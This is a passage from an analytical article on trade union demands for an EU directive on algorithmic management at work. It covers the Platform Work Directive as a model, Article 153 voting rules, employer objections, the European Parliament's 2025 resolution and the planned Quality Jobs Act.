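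1. **Information:** As early as possible, the employer tells the technicians in plain language what the program does, which data it uses, what consequences its output has and where they can complain. Their representatives receive a fuller account, including who can see the data and how the demands of each job will change.
2. **Impact assessment:** Before introducing the program, the employer assesses its effects on working conditions, fundamental rights and equality, together with unions and worker representatives.
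3. **Expert advice:** The representatives may appoint an outside expert at the employer's expense.
4. **Agreement on monitoring:** The employer may use the program to monitor technicians only if it proves a justified interest and reaches an agreement with the union or the worker representatives. The consent of individual technicians is not enough, because the employer has more power than they do.
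5. **Human decisions:** A manager who decides about a technician must apply criteria agreed with the employees' side and cannot simply point to the program's result. The directive would protect managers who overrule the program.
6. **Review:** The employer repeats the assessment of fundamental rights and equality regularly. Representatives can demand changes or restrictions, and technicians can have decisions about them checked and revised.

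German works councils already have several of these rights, including access to employer-paid experts and co-determination over monitoring software. The directive would therefore change more in countries with weaker worker representation.

However, the rule on monitoring would be stricter than German law. The ETUC does not propose a conciliation committee like Germany's, so monitoring would remain forbidden until the employees' side agreed. But the ETUC also wants to allow national flexibility, which might let Germany keep its committees.

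The ETUC also leaves open who would assess the effects on fundamental rights. It calls for an independent assessment but wants the employer to carry it out.

The resolution contains several bans. Employers could not:

- collect data from outside working hours or the workplace, from private rooms, or from private conversations, especially those with worker representatives
- process data on workers' emotional or psychological state
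- use systems whose predictions violate fundamental rights, for example by predicting whether someone will join a union
- leave decisions about a person's employment entirely to software.

The ban on data from outside the workplace would need more careful wording. Taken literally, it could stop a company from using a service technician's location to assign the nearest repair.

### The Platform Work Directive as a model

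The ETUC wrote in 2022 that the new law should build on the "Posting of Worker Directive", which governs employees whom companies send temporarily to another country. It almost certainly meant the Platform Work Directive, because it had just complained that the draft of that law covered only platforms. In its March 2025 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, the ETUC called the Platform Work Directive's chapter on algorithmic management a strong foundation for a law covering all workplaces.

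The Platform Work Directive applies to work arranged through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. It gives people who work through them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

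The unions want it extended because, they argue, a warehouse worker whose pace depends on software is in much the same position as a courier directed by an app, but has fewer rights against the software. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite a survey in which 42 percent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. This figure includes AI of any kind, so it does not show how many companies manage people with software.

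In its AI strategy of late 2024, industriAll Europe also wanted to extend the rules to all sectors. It cited a study by the consultancy Syndex, which found that automation in industry had reduced physical strain but increased mental strain, fatigue and burnout. The finding supports the concern about workload, but it is about automation in general, not specifically software that manages people.

Complying with such rules could cost a factory more than a delivery platform. A platform may run its whole business through one system, while a factory may use many programs, some of them old, that each assign or record a little work. The factory's management would first have to find out which of these programs the directive covers.

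### Article 153 and the votes a directive would need

Article 153 TFEU allows the EU to set minimum requirements for working life. Member states may keep or adopt stricter rules, so a directive would not force Germany to weaken co-determination. Directives under the article must also avoid burdens that would hold back small and medium-sized companies.

A directive's content determines how hard it would be to adopt. In most areas of Article 153, Parliament and the Council decide together, and the Council needs only a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. In a few areas, including co-determination, every government must agree and Parliament is only consulted.

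| Demand | Area in Article 153(1) | Vote in the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to health and safety | Working environment (a) | Qualified majority |
| Explain systems, review decisions and limit monitoring | Working conditions (b) | Qualified majority |
| Inform and consult worker representatives | Information and consultation (e) | Qualified majority |
| Stop software from dismissing people | Working conditions (b) or protection on dismissal (d) | Qualified majority under (b), unanimity under (d) |
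| Require worker representatives' agreement to monitoring | Probably co-determination (f) | Unanimity under (f) |

The Platform Work Directive offers a way to avoid the problem with dismissals. Its legal basis is the treaty provision on working conditions, together with the EU's power over data protection, and it already requires a human to decide whether to end a platform worker's contract.

Co-determination is harder to legislate. Lawmakers could ban monitoring as a matter of working conditions and let collective agreements make exceptions, as the EU's Working Time Directive already does for some of its rules. But a law's legal basis has to match its main purpose, and the ETUC describes stronger bargaining and participation rights as the key element of the directive it wants. A government that opposed these rights could argue that they require unanimity.

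Article 153 also excludes pay, the right of association, strikes and lockouts. A directive could require employers to explain how software calculates a bonus, but it could not set the bonus.

### What the metal industry's employers agreed to

Less than three months after the ETUC's resolution, industriAll Europe signed joint conclusions on AI with Ceemet, the European federation of metal and electrical employers. Through its national members, Ceemet represents 200,000 companies, most of them small or medium-sized.

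In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der europäischen Metall- und Elektroindustrie* (2023), industriAll Europe and Ceemet both support consulting workers early when a company decides on a new AI system, including on its design and use. Both say that monitoring needs a clear and agreed purpose, that companies should regularly check data for bias, and that people should have the last word on decisions an algorithm proposes. They warn that AI can intensify work and erode skills, two of the harms IG Metall describes in its fact sheet.

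Several of the two federations' commitments are conditional. Consultation follows national rules, and a human takes the final decision on personnel matters "where necessary". They do not call for a directive, employer-paid experts or a right for worker representatives to refuse monitoring. They also do not say what should happen if an employer ignores the conclusions.

industriAll Europe had not abandoned the idea of a separate law, as it called for one four months later. The joint text is best read as the common ground between the two sides. Ceemet could accept many of the unions' principles when they were guidance, but that does not mean it would accept them as enforceable rights.

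### The argument over a new law

Employers mainly argue that the EU already has enough rules. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025), business groups describe the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law as a comprehensive framework. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom saw no current need for additional labour law on AI. Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026) reports that BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, warned more generally that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness.

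The unions answer that each of these laws leaves gaps, and the Commission's own description supports them on this point. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), the Commission told Parliament that the GDPR covers such systems only where they process personal data, and the AI Act only where they count as AI. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets.

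Employers could reply that EU safety law already requires them to protect workers' health in every aspect of their work, including from unreasonable targets, and that the EU should enforce its existing laws before adding another. This is a good argument against repeating existing duties, but enforcement is difficult if workers and inspectors do not know what the software does.

Some evidence suggests that workers lack this information. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) cites a survey in which less than half of employed people said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies. Only 18 percent had received a detailed explanation. These figures support a right to information more than they support the ETUC's whole procedure.

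The cost of that procedure is harder to judge. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The result is encouraging for consultation, but evidence from three companies doesn't show what a formal impact assessment would cost a small employer in a country without works councils.

### How far Parliament followed the unions

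The European Parliament's employment committee voted for a directive on 11 November 2025, by 41 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*. Before the full Parliament voted, the conservative EPP group had the word "legislative" removed from the resolution, so that Parliament asked only for a "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*. Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions.

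The amendment made the request less explicit, but the recommendations attached to it still read like the outline of a law, with definitions, bans and duties for employers. They match the ETUC's text on many points, though not on the power of worker representatives:

| Question | ETUC, 2022 | Parliament, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Any software that processes workers' data or affects their employment | Automated monitoring and decision-making systems, as in the Platform Work Directive |
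| What must the employer do before introducing a system? | Carry out a broad impact assessment with worker representatives | Inform workers, consult representatives on systems that directly affect matters such as pay or working time, and assess health and safety risks |
| Who pays for experts? | The employer | Not specified |
| Does monitoring need agreement? | Yes | No |
| Which decisions must a human take? | All decisions that affect employment | Hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline |

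Parliament wants employers to consult under an existing directive from 2002. For major changes in how work is organised, that directive requires employers to seek an agreement with worker representatives, but they may go ahead without one. It applies only to companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, depending on which threshold the member state chooses. Employees of smaller companies would receive information but might have no right to consultation.

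Parliament's proposed bans are closer to the ETUC's. Parliament wants to prohibit the processing of data on workers' emotions, private communications and likely union activity. It would let employers track a worker's location during working hours as far as the task strictly requires, which solves the problem of the service technician. Parliament goes further than the ETUC on biometric data. Its ban has no stated exception, so it might even stop a company from using fingerprints to control access to a dangerous machine.

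Parliament also wants employers to compensate workers when a decision based on algorithmic management violates their rights, which the AI Act does not require.

Parliament based its request on the same treaty provisions as the Platform Work Directive. Such a proposal would need only a qualified majority in the Council, but relying on a qualified majority would be much harder to justify if the proposal also contained the ETUC's rule on monitoring.

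### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Commission had already promised to act. In September 2024, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Roxana Mînzatu, the incoming commissioner for social rights, for "an initiative on algorithmic management", as Social Europe's *Open letter algorithmic management and the future of work in Europe* notes. The Commission later made the initiative part of its planned Quality Jobs Act, which is also meant to cover subjects such as health and safety and subcontracting.

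After Parliament's vote, the ETUC called for a separate directive within the Quality Jobs Act, in a statement that industriAll Europe published. By then the unions' demands had grown. The ETUC wanted the directive to include measures against market concentration, and in October 2025 industriAll Europe had asked for rules to keep AI's energy use in line with European climate goals. Neither demand fits easily into a directive on working conditions, and including them could make it harder to find a legal basis and a majority.

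The Commission replied to Parliament on 10 March 2026. It repeated its general commitment to respond with a legislative act, but only after consulting employers and unions. It also stressed enforcing existing rules and said it would consider "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. A source in Parliament told Agence Europe that this was "real doublespeak".

A second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it concerned ways to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. In a reaction also published by industriAll Europe, the ETUC thought the Commission had chosen the right issues but was not ambitious enough, and objected that it often listed non-binding measures as options. In late August, the Commission had still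 not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*.

At the end of November 2026, the proposal was still outstanding. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management.

Even then, employees would have to wait for new rights, because Parliament and the Council must agree on the text and member states must write it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws in December 2026. At the same pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would take effect in the member states at the end of 2031.
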